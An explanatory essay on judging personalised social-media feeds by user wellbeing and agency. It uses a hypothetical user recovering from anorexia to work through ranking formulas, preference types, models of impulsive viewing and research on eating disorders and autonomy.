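# Evaluating Personalised Recommendations for User Wellbeing and Agency

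## What does a personalised feed do, and what are wellbeing and agency?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user from a large pool. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube use recommender systems to fill their feeds, the scrolling streams of posts and videos that people see when they open the app. Each feed is personalised, meaning that the software predicts what a particular person will watch or react to and puts the most likely items first, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon and Netflix brought the technique to a mass public around 2000, and social media companies adopted it only in the 2010s. Until then, a typical feed showed whatever the accounts a person followed had posted or shared,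 newest first.

Under the older, newest-first design, feeds had come to hold more posts than people could keep up with. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. Newest-first order also affects which posts people miss, and it favours accounts that post constantly. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that it rewards spam-like behaviour.

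Personalisation is also good at serving small audiences. Narayanan's example is restaurants in Princeton, New Jersey, a town too small for anyone to run an account about its food. TikTok can still find the occasional Princeton restaurant video among many accounts and show it to someone who likes both food and Princeton. Finding a small audience can matter more to someone with an illness that nobody around them has had, because software can connect them with the few people who have been through it. People also occasionally learn something about themselves from a feed. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) cites a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting to her.

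Nora is a hypothetical user recovering from anorexia. She wants recovery content, meaning videos that people present as support for recovering from an eating disorder, and she follows several accounts that make it. But when a diet video comes up, she slows down and often watches to the end, then wishes she hadn't. Her feed could be based on what she asks for or on what she looks at, and these would lead to different recommendations.

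### Eating disorders and attention

Eating disorders are psychiatric illnesses that disturb how a person eats, and how they think and feel about eating, enough to damage their health or daily life. People with anorexia nervosa eat so little that they become dangerously undernourished. They intensely fear gaining weight and often cannot see how ill they are. People with bulimia nervosa binge repeatedly and then try to undo the binges. Binge-eating disorder also involves repeated binges, but without the attempts to undo them. Anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any psychiatric illness. Many people recover from eating disorders, usually slowly and often with relapses.

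Preoccupation with food, weight and shape is part of the illness. It comes partly from fear, since people who judge their worth by their bodies tend to check them and compare them with other people's. Hunger also contributes. In the 1940s, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota underfed healthy male volunteers for several months. Many of the men began to think and talk about food for much of the day, and some took to reading cookbooks.

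So when Nora lingers on a diet video, it may be a symptom of an eating disorder, but people with eating disorders also watch cooking videos for ordinary reasons. A recommender system that records only viewing time has no data to distinguish the two cases.

### From a pool of videos to a feed

Most large platforms build a feed in roughly the same way. They first remove content that breaks their rules. An ordinary diet video doesn't break any, and neither does borderline content, which violates no law or platform rule but may harm some people, especially when they see it repeatedly.

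The remaining items can number in the billions, too many to examine individually for each user, so a fast, rough filter cuts them to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X (2026) describes two sources of candidates for its "For You" feed. One is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search across the whole platform. The software represents each user and each post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Nora's candidates would therefore include new videos from the recovery accounts she follows and videos from strangers that resemble what she has watched before.

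Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate, such as finishing the video, liking it or sharing it. As Narayanan summarises it, the model relies on how similar users responded to similar posts. Age and location help when someone first joins, but past behaviour soon matters far more. X's model predicts fifteen actions for each post, including replying, following the author and reporting the post.

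The system then combines the predictions into a single score. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight that the platform gives it. Suppose a platform counts only two actions, with a weight of 1 for finishing a video and 2 for liking it, and that Nora's candidates have come down to two videos. (All the numbers are invented.)

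| Video | Chance she finishes it | Chance she likes it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.84 |
| Recovery video | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.70 |

The diet video scores higher, so Nora sees it first. She is five times as likely to like the recovery video, but likes are rare and add too little to this sum to offset the difference in viewing.

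The result depends on the weights. If the platform raised the weight on liking above 3.75, the recovery video would come first; at 4, it would lead by 0.90 to 0.88. People choose these weights and change them. According to Narayanan's account of leaked company documents, Facebook counted a reshare as worth thirty likes in 2018. In 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The sum can also include factors other than engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing. Brown reproduces a simplified formula that adds points for likes, comments, shares and viewing time and subtracts them for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. A platform could also subtract points for diet content, if it chose to and could recognise such content reliably.

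After scoring, the system sorts the candidates and usually adjusts the order for variety. X lowers the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly. That rule would do little for Nora, because it would not affect ten diet videos by ten different people.

In the last step, the system learns from what the user does. When Nora watches the diet video to the end, the platform records this, and the model may then estimate her chance of finishing a similar video at 0.85 instead of 0.80. Similar videos now score higher, and more of them get through the first rough filter. If she keeps watching, the result can be a rabbit hole, a run of similar recommendations that grows as the user engages with it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), an early synthesis by researchers from universities, the BBC, Meta, Google and Spotify, described most working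 recommenders as "myopic" because they predicted a user's immediate response to the next batch of items, but not where a long series of batches might lead.

Recommendation systems can't reliably predict whether a particular person will engage with a particular post. Narayanan reported in 2023 that people engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are much better at finding groups of people who will respond to a given kind of video, which is how Nora can get good recovery content from strangers and also how the diet videos reach her.

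### Signals and preferences

All the model's information about Nora comes from signals, some more deliberate than others. An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers interest, such as viewing time. An explicit signal is a direct statement of what the user wants, such as pressing "not interested" or answering a survey. Schnabel and colleagues (2020) point out that the system collects implicit signals passively, which leaves people little control over what it uses, while explicit signals require effort from the user.

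Platforms rely more on implicit feedback because there is much more of it. Narayanan roughly estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years will leave a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped. YouTube's researchers gave this reason in 2016 for training their model on completed views, even though the site had thumbs-up buttons and surveys. Platforms do also use surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) distinguishes questions about a single item from questions about a person's overall experience, such as YouTube's request to rate the day's visit. Few people answer, so platforms commonly train a second model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

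An explicit signal can act on a feed in two ways. If Nora mutes a word on X, the system drops posts containing it before it scores anything. If she presses "not interested", a system of this type may only learn to predict when she will press it again. Suppose the invented platform gives that action a weight of −5 and predicts a 0.01 chance that she will press it on the next diet video. The penalty of 0.05 lowers the video's score from 0.84 to 0.79, and it still ranks first.

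Moehring and colleagues sort signals more finely, along four scales: from impulsive to deliberative, from effortless to onerous, from inferred to stated, and from ambiguous to clear. They expect feeds that rely more on signals towards the second end of each scale to match people's aspirations better. This seems right for most users but is less clear for Nora, because their report lists long watch time as an example of deliberative behaviour, and hers may not be deliberative. The report allows for exceptions, such as people in a disorganised mental state who spend a long time looking through videos because they cannot decide.

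The signals are evidence of a person's preferences, which can be revealed, stated or reflective. A revealed preference, an idea from economics, is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, which for Nora is diet videos. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and Nora says recovery content. A reflective preference is what a person wants after informed and unhurried thought. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which presents a browser extension for adjusting YouTube's short-video feed, separates reflective from stated preferences because people often cannot produce a reflective preference on demand. They have to work it out, and it changes as their goals do.

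Brown draws the same distinction using the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated first-order desires, for things we spontaneously want, from second-order desires, which are about what we want to want. Frankfurt's standard example was the unwilling addict, who craves a drug and wishes he did not. Similarly, Nora is drawn to diet videos and wishes she were not.

To show how little behaviour reveals, Brown imagines pausing on a video for twelve seconds and lists six explanations that would all look the same in the log. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have just caught his eye, and he may have no preference either way, prefer the video he skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. He may have hated it, or he may not have been watching because his spouse was talking to him. Nora adds a seventh explanation, that the video frightened her.

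The gap between behaviour and preference also exists outside illness. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Researchers have also built formal models of a person with two conflicting sets of preferences. Yet Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, complain that their field still treats behaviour as truth and preferences as stable. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and question whether there is any coherent justification for the standard account, in which recommender systems estimate people's preferences to recommend good items.

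Asking people what they want helps, but their answers can differ from what they would want on reflection. On a bad evening, Nora might search for diet videos, follow two accounts that make them and mark a recovery video "not interested". These are all explicit choices, but they may not match what she would want after a night's sleep. No button records a reflective preference directly, so someone has to infer it or help the person find it, and either can go wrong.

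### Wellbeing and agency

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes. Stray and colleagues found little consensus on a definition, which they thought was one reason research on social media had reported both good and bad effects. Four components are enough for judging a feed. Momentary mood is how a person feels now. Satisfaction with life is how they judge their life as a whole. Health covers body and mind, and functioning is whether they can eat with friends, study, work and sleep. Researchers have questionnaires for all four. A post can improve one component while worsening another. A diet video might calm Nora for a minute but make dinner harder, while a frank account of someone's recovery might upset her but help her keep going.

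Agency is a person's ability to form their own goals and to make the feed follow those goals. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Nora may know exactly what she wants and find no setting that delivers it. Or every setting may work perfectly, but months of similar videos have shaped what she thinks she wants. Stray and colleagues use the terms slightly differently, calling power over the feed "control" and keeping "agency" for power over the rest of one's life, such as getting an education or finding a job. They also warn that people can feel in control without being in control, citing an experiment in which people reported more satisfaction with a feed when they had controls, even though the controls worked at random. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, add that tools that only nominally empower people mostly shift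 responsibility for protection onto them.

A feed can raise wellbeing while lowering agency. Suppose Nora asks for diet videos during a bad week. The platform infers from her history that she has an eating disorder and withholds the videos without telling her. If they would have set back her recovery, the feed has protected her health. But it has also overridden her request based on a guess about her mind that she had no chance to dispute.

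If the platform instead does as she asks, she has more control over her feed, but her health suffers. Stray and colleagues asked in 2022 whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, for a platform to override a person's expressed wish to see diet videos if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder and research shows that such videos harm people who have one. They left the question open.

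If the illness produced Nora's request, granting it serves only the second half of agency, and the case for refusing looks stronger. But the same argument could be made against anything an ill person asks for, and people with eating disorders still have their own views about how to live. The case for refusing is easier to trust when the refusal was her idea. If Nora had muted diet videos on a good day and told the app to hold her to it, a feed that kept them out in the bad week would follow her goals and also protect her health.

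## Why can giving people what they watch leave them worse off?

Companies that run feeds usually earn more when people stay longer, so they have a reason to show Nora whatever holds her attention. But a company that cared only about her happiness could do the same by mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that is designed to give its users as much value as possible but has almost no data on how much value they get. It can record what they do, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

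They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping someone will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes only by how much the guest ate will refill the bowl either way.

### One more video

In the model, each user has two selves. The considered self, or "system 2", thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self, or "system 1", reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one before the considered self can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the considered self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

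Four numbers determine how a visit goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as it wants more.
- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere. The paper usually sets it to 1.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants another. The paper calls this "span".
- p is the chance that an item appeals to impulse and carries the user on to the next. The paper calls this "moreishness".

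A session has two phases. In the first, Nora still wants more. She always watches the first video, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of videos in this phase is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q). Each video is worth v to her and takes time worth W. Impulse makes no difference in this phase, because she would have kept watching anyway.

Then she has had enough. If the last video she wanted doesn't appeal to impulse, she leaves at once and the second phase is empty. With probability p it does appeal, and she watches at least one unwanted video. With probability p² she watches at least two. The expected number is p + p² + …, or p/(1−p). She gets nothing from these videos, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

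Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected net value = (v−W)/(1−q) − Wp/(1−p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. Nora wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each, so the first phase is worth 5 to her. The value of the rest depends on p.

| p | Videos she wants | Videos she doesn't want | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
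| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

As p rises, the sessions get longer and Nora gets less out of them. Once p passes 5/6, a visit leaves her worse off. In the model, her considered self can foresee this, so she stops opening the app, and both her session length and her net value fall to zero. The figures of 19 and −4 in the last row show what would happen if she opened it anyway. Engagement therefore peaks at p = 5/6, where a visit is worth nothing to her. A company that kept adjusting its content to lengthen her sessions would see them get longer until she quit.

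People do end up in sessions like the one in the last row. A friend's link might bring Nora into the app before she has decided to visit, or she might underestimate how hard it will be to stop. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) found in *Digital Addiction* that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. They used their own economic model to estimate that these problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate comes from a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, which they revisited in a 2026 policy brief.

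### Crisps and salad

A company can change p, q and v only indirectly, for example by showing more of one kind of video, favouring shorter ones or switching on autoplay. It doesn't observe how each change shifts the three numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the company can reach the "content manifold". Whether more engagement means more welfare depends on which direction the company moves across this set.

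In Nora's example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens her average session from 11 videos to 14 but cuts the value of her visit from 4 to 1. Raising q from 0.9 to about 0.92 also lengthens her average session to 14, because she now wants 13 videos instead of 10, but it increases the value of her visit to 5.5. A company that looked only at average session length couldn't tell the two changes apart.

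One change often affects several numbers. For example, a funnier video may be both more valuable and harder to stop after. Suppose that v starts at 1.3 and rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to p. With no pull from impulse, Nora watches 10 videos and gains 3. At p = 0.5 she watches 11 and gains 4, so some pull leaves her better off. At p = 0.8 she watches 14 and gains only 2.2. Engagement peaks at about 16.5 videos, where her gain is zero. A company guided by engagement would therefore increase Nora's gain at first and then reduce it.

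Engagement can also be a poor guide to welfare when people aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to learn to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If p is zero, 20 videos that each give a net value of 0.2 are worth 4 in total, while 10 videos that each give 0.5 are worth 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for welfare only if it is more moreish, or if it holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item.

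The paper compares the bad case to crisps and the good case to salad. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing whatever people consume most gets close to the best result for them, just as a host can safely keep refilling a salad bowl. The paper doesn't call for banning crisps, since people enjoy them.

They suggest several ways for a platform to work out which it is serving. One is to ask people after a session how happy they were with the time they spent. Even a few answers can show whether longer sessions are better. In Nora's example, with p at 0.9, a session of t videos is worth 0.75 − 0.25t on average, so she breaks even at three videos and loses more with each one after that. With p at 0.5, longer sessions are worth more, except among the shortest ones.

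The number of visitors also helps show whether people value the content or keep watching on impulse. If sessions lengthen while fewer people come, the content is probably moreish, because the decision to visit is a considered one. A platform could also suggest a break during a session. People who still want more will carry on afterwards, while those watching only on impulse will often leave. Autoplay removes breaks, so if switching it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

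Another suggestion is to ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 people, mostly undergraduates, over 1,445 social media sessions in a week. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, and controlling for the gap halved the effect of length. This fits the model, in which only the unwanted videos cause the loss. But the participants reported both the gap and the regret themselves, and those who already regretted a session may have remembered the gap as larger. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against making regret the only target, since people who never open the app have no sessions to regret.

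### Designing for temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, turned a similar split into a design for a recommender system. In their model, each item has two qualities for each user, "enrichment", which is its real value to that person, and "temptation", which is its pull in the moment. People choose by a weighted mix of the two:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1−λ) × temptation

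Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a low value means that temptation dominates. The method relies on the assumption that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. The software can then estimate enrichment and temptation separately by comparing ratings with choices.

People may ignore the most enriching items a system recommends. One author ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it four months later, unwatched. He finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The design therefore scores each item by multiplying its value by the chance that the person will choose it, then adding the average value of what they would do instead, multiplied by the chance that they won't choose it. It recommends the item with the highest score.

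Suppose the system has three videos for Nora (the numbers are again invented). Her alternative might be bad, such as scrolling through another app (worth 2), or good, such as calling a friend (worth 6).

| Video | Value if she watches | Chance she watches | Total with the bad alternative | Total with the good alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long recovery documentary | 8 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Short recovery video | 5 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
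| Diet video | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

With the bad alternative, the short recovery video is the best recommendation because Nora will probably watch it. With the good alternative, the documentary is best, mainly because she will probably skip it and call her friend. The diet video is not the best choice in either case, and adding it to the page would do harm by drawing her away from everything else. In a standard recommender, an extra option at most takes a moment to ignore.

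Anwar and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items. They compared their method with four others, which recommended by enrichment alone, by temptation alone, by ratings or by clicks. Their method gave users the most enrichment, even when it had to estimate the hidden qualities from past behaviour. When the alternatives off the platform were tempting but poor, recommending by clicks or temptation alone did better than recommending by ratings or enrichment alone, because it kept users away from something worse. Anwar and colleagues give the example of cat videos that keep someone from gambling online.

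They then used real film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. It doesn't record which films people were offered and passed over, so they simulated those choices, fitted their model to the result, and treated the model's estimates as true in a simulated test of the method. The method did best there too, which shows that it works if people behave as the model assumes. Testing that assumption would require a trial with live users. The authors also think the design suits YouTube and Netflix, where people pick what to watch, better than Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same thing. A feed that plays the next video automatically seems closer to Instagram in this respect.

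### Is watching evidence of enjoyment?

Most people who finish a video probably enjoyed it, and there is a reasonable case for treating their behaviour as evidence of what they want. Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that in platforms' own trials, people with engagement-ranked feeds return more often over the long run than people with newest-first feeds. When platforms ask users what they think of a post, the answers usually correlate closely with engagement. He adds that engineers often argue that people reveal their preferences by engaging, and that it would be paternalistic for a company to judge quality for them.

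*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites similar evidence from outside social media. In a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, personalised rankings produced substantial, though uneven, gains for consumers compared with a single bestseller list. But economists usually calculate such gains from people's choices, so the experiment can't show whether choices are a good measure of welfare.

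Return visits are better evidence of benefit to the user than session length. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse can keep Nora in the app, but she comes back only by deliberate choice. Cunningham says that companies care more about whether people return than about how much they engage on a given day. But he explains that engagement tracks quality poorly when people can't judge quality on sight. If shops sold apples only by how they looked, he writes, customers would get good-looking apples with little taste. Selecting by engagement works for jokes and pictures, because people can judge them in a moment. It often fails for factual claims, and seems likely to fail for health advice too.

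People also seem to watch things they don't want. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) studied a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, for 7,601 people who had reported at least one video or flagged it as unwanted. The share of each video that they watched followed the same pattern for flagged videos as for the rest. Some of the viewing time on flagged videos may have been spent flagging them, which takes several taps, but a system that relied on viewing time would still have counted it as interest.

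A person may use a service every day, with no lapse of self-control, and still wish it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms benefited their users. When the researchers included the harm of being left out while others used the platforms, the benefit became a loss. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, students without a TikTok account would have paid $67 to have others deactivate theirs, and students without an Instagram account would have paid $39. Students who used the apps may still have been right to keep using them, given that their friends did.

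### How much rests on the assumptions?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat items as independent, so one video doesn't alter the pull of the next, but real feeds are built so that it does. In *WatchLens* (2026), an experiment with 1,000 popular short videos, sessions were longer when the software followed each video with similar ones, and total viewing time grew the most. This suggests that p depends on the sequence as well as the individual videos. If p rises during a session, the simple formula will underestimate how long people get stuck.

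The model also assumes that users don't change over time. Allcott and colleagues found that social media use is habit-forming and that people pay too little attention to this when they decide how much to use it. Today's session can therefore raise tomorrow's p, and a feed may change what people want as well as how strongly they want it. Users can try to train the feed in return, but in the later two-self model of *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the considered self sometimes has to use the service less to do so. If someone wants calm music for work but listens longer to something livelier, the algorithm will keep recommending the livelier music as long as they keep playing it.

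The split between two selves is also open to doubt. Ahmed and colleagues favour a rival psychological account, in which a person makes a single quick calculation at each moment from the expected reward, the effort and the alternatives. On this account, people often watch the next video because it takes no effort. The main result doesn't seem to depend on there being two selves, though. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) simulated users who give too much weight to the present. A feed that put the most engaging posts first produced the most views but led these users to consume more than was good for them.

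Giving the considered self the final say is harder to justify. Kleinberg and colleagues assume it without arguing for it at length. Economists call the general approach "preference purification" because it tries to remove the errors from people's choices to find what they really want. Critics object that it assumes a perfectly rational person inside the real one, and that psychology offers no evidence of such a person. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the approach without this assumption, by asking whether someone's attitudes fit together. Anwar and colleagues say that any recommender has to serve one self or the other, and suggest letting users choose at the start. They expect people to pick the design that resists temptation, because the considered self would be making the choice. But considered judgement can also be wrong. For example, someone who thinks all light entertainment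 is a waste of time may underrate how much an evening of it helps them.

### Where illness fits badly

The model's division into two selves fits Nora, who wants to recover, fairly well, but its treatment of harm does not. It never values an item below zero, so the worst a video can do is waste her time, whereas a diet video might also make dinner harder. If each unwanted video means a loss of 1 in time and another 2 in harm, the value of her visit falls from 4 to 2 at p = 0.5 and from 1 to −7 at p = 0.8. This calculation still leaves out any harm that builds up across sessions.

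Anorexia also doesn't look like a general failure to resist impulses. In *Intact delay discounting but more optimal reward‐based decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Bernardoni, King and colleagues (2026) compared 80 acutely ill patients with 80 healthy people in a computer game. Players chose between a small coin nearby and a larger one further away, then waited while their character fetched it. The two groups discounted delayed rewards about equally, although the study could have missed a small difference. Earlier results are mixed. Of the ten studies of acutely ill people in the systematic review *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa*, five reported more patience than in healthy people and five reported no difference. The impulse model may suit bulimia better, which researchers have linked to less patience, according to *Waiting for it*. None of these tasks measured attention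 to diet videos, and fear may keep Nora from looking away from them even if she is patient about money.

The most serious difficulty is that a person's considered values may support their illness. According to *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values*, people with anorexia generally see their symptoms as consistent with who they are and central to who they want to be. Someone who values discipline may see restricting food as proof of it. But *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* cites interviews in which patients described a struggle and were not content with anorexia as a "life choice", and *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* reports that anorexia fits some of a person's values but conflicts with others, such as those about relationships or work.

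Some philosophers therefore call the values that come from the disorder "pathological" and deny that they are the patient's own. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* points out that this view is harder to defend when the illness has lastingly changed a person's identity. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* lists five different positions that patients themselves seem to take, including that the well self is the authentic one, that the illness is part of a single self, and that there are two selves, both equally authentic.

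Suppose that, before she sought treatment, Nora had planned her evenings around diet videos and believed they were helping her. She would have rated them highly in a survey, watched for exactly as long as she intended and kept watching after every suggested break. By all three measures, the videos would have counted as good for her.

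## How can content that serves a person's goals be told from content that undermines them?

All three measures relied on Nora's judgement at the time, and her illness had shaped that judgement. Expert ratings of the videos wouldn't be enough either, because a video that sets her back may not harm her brother.

Philosophers, computer scientists and eating-disorder researchers have each worked on part of this problem. Together, their ideas suggest six questions to ask about what a feed shows someone:

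1. **Goal:** Does the content fit a goal that the person holds on reflection?
2. **Hindsight:** Are they glad afterwards that they saw it?
3. **Health:** What happens to their condition over the following weeks?
4. **Repetition:** Does any harm come from the single item, or from seeing many like it?
5. **Control:** Can they change course, and does the feed then change?
6. **Origin:** Did the feed itself produce the goal?

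This set of six questions is a synthesis that none of these researchers proposed. Each question can give the wrong answer on its own.

### What does the person want on reflection?

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, classify Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict as internalist. On internalist theories, people act autonomously when they act on motives they recognise as their own. Externalist theories instead require that people respond to good reasons, judged by standards others could share.

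Judging content by a person's goals assumes an internalist view, in which what is good for someone depends on what they themselves value. A note Nora wrote to herself on a good day, while she wasn't looking at a feed, would be good evidence of her goals.

Nora may have several goals at once. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A diet video might suit Nora's picture of herself as disciplined but get in the way of friendships she values. Both motives can still be her own. *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* gives the example of a woman who cares equally about being a mother and about her profession, and who must choose between her daughter's dance recital and an important work meeting. It is reasonable for her to feel torn.

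*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 wanted from a news feed with what they reacted to. Each participant had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond instinctively. Half the posts came from high-quality sources, and the rest came from an unreliable outlet, a conspiracy page and two highly partisan pages. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from the high-quality sources but had not engaged with those sources more than with the rest.

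Twenty participants went on to an interview. They chose one of three fictional users, said which values should guide that person's feed, and built the feed from 15 posts. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed even less than random selections did. They put more reliable sources near the top, and they mixed political views about as much as the engagement-ranked feed did. This is some evidence against the fear that people who choose for themselves will exclude opposing political views.

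The study probably makes the gap look larger and more consistent than it is. Participants counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed but gave it no more than one coin. That was easy to do, because half the posts were low-quality and participants were told to act on instinct. The researchers wanted to know how people explained the gap, so they left out the four who showed none. Participants were also designing for somebody else, and people may well give a stranger more science and less gossip than they would want for themselves.

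Four of the twenty built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a company would. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. A person can therefore have a clear goal and still choose content that works against it, as Nora would if she followed a diet account that called itself a recovery account.

Goals are least useful as a guide when someone sincerely wants what is ruining them. Frankfurt imagined a willing addict as well as an unwilling one. The willing addict craves the drug and is happy to crave it. Bonicalzi and colleagues consider it a weakness of Frankfurt's theory that it may imply this man is autonomous.

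### Would they say the same later?

Kanwal and Tran suggest a standard they call reflective endorsement, which judges a series of interactions by the preferences the person has at the end of it. The series does badly if the person would by then have preferred some readily available alternative. To apply this to a feed, a researcher could ask Nora on Friday whether she is glad she saw Tuesday's videos. She might be glad she saw a frank account of someone's recovery, even though it upset her at the time.

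Judgments made in hindsight can also be biased. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences had been weak. Some viewers will therefore approve of whatever they happened to watch. A feed can also change the values viewers use to judge it. If months of diet videos convinced Nora that being thin mattered more than anything else, she would approve of those videos in hindsight.

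The answer also depends on when someone asks. Kanwal and Tran's measure uses a fixed end date, and they acknowledge that a different date could give a different result. In two years, Nora may be appalled by videos she approved of before treatment.

### What happens over several weeks?

People may not notice harm to themselves, or may not mind it, so researchers need to assess their wellbeing separately. Useful evidence would include changes in Nora's eating, sleep, mood and contact with friends over several weeks. Ideally, researchers would compare her with similar people who had different feeds, since therapy or a stressful month at work could cause the same changes.

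Asking people about their experience of a feed can reveal harm that no rating of a single video would. In *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026) spoke to people who had had eating disorders about using social media during recovery. One described a "constant everyday battle with your algorithm". She could challenge each harmful message, but doing so every time she opened an app was draining. Some participants had left social media altogether to protect their recovery.

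A drop in a viewer's mood over several weeks doesn't always count against the content. War reporting can lower her mood for a month even when she has good reason to watch it. Recovery can also be frightening. *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* describes patients who are distressed by their physical decline but fear that treatment will take away their sense of control. If a video persuaded such a patient to start treatment, her anxiety might rise before her health improved.

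Conversely, if a feed improved Nora's health by secretly withholding content she asked for, a health questionnaire would not detect her loss of agency.

### Is it the video or the repetition?

If harm came from particular videos, a platform could label them once and remove them for everyone. Shrestha and colleagues looked into what such labels would need to capture. They interviewed 12 Australian professionals who work on body image and eating disorders, and ran five focus groups with 18 people who had had an eating disorder. From the interviews and earlier research they drew up eight categories of relevant content:

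- weight loss and other changes to body shape
- drugs for weight loss or physical performance
- recovery from eating disorders
- cosmetic surgery and minor cosmetic procedures
- beauty tutorials
- food and nutrition
- exercise
- body checking, in which creators inspect their own bodies on camera

The categories are topics, and most of them contain both harmful and harmless material. For each category, focus group participants listed what social media can show and what it must not. They were firmly against advertisements for weight-loss drugs, but their views on much of the other content depended on its details. One professional said that different people might rate the same item red, amber or green. Another pointed out that many people would be "absolutely fine" watching it, and suggested separate labels for the general public and for people at risk.

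Even two sets of labels would miss a lot, because people at risk differ from one another and change over time. A recovery video set in a hospital may mean little to someone who has recovered, but someone who is newly ill might compare herself with the patient and decide she isn't sick enough to need help. The comments matter too. One professional described a very underweight creator who never mentioned eating disorders, but whose commenters did and asked for diet tips. TikTok replied that the account didn't break its guidelines.

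The scheme also reflects who took part. Most participants were white women, most of those with lived experience had had anorexia, and the researchers excluded anyone who was currently ill. Someone in the middle of an eating disorder might sort the examples differently.

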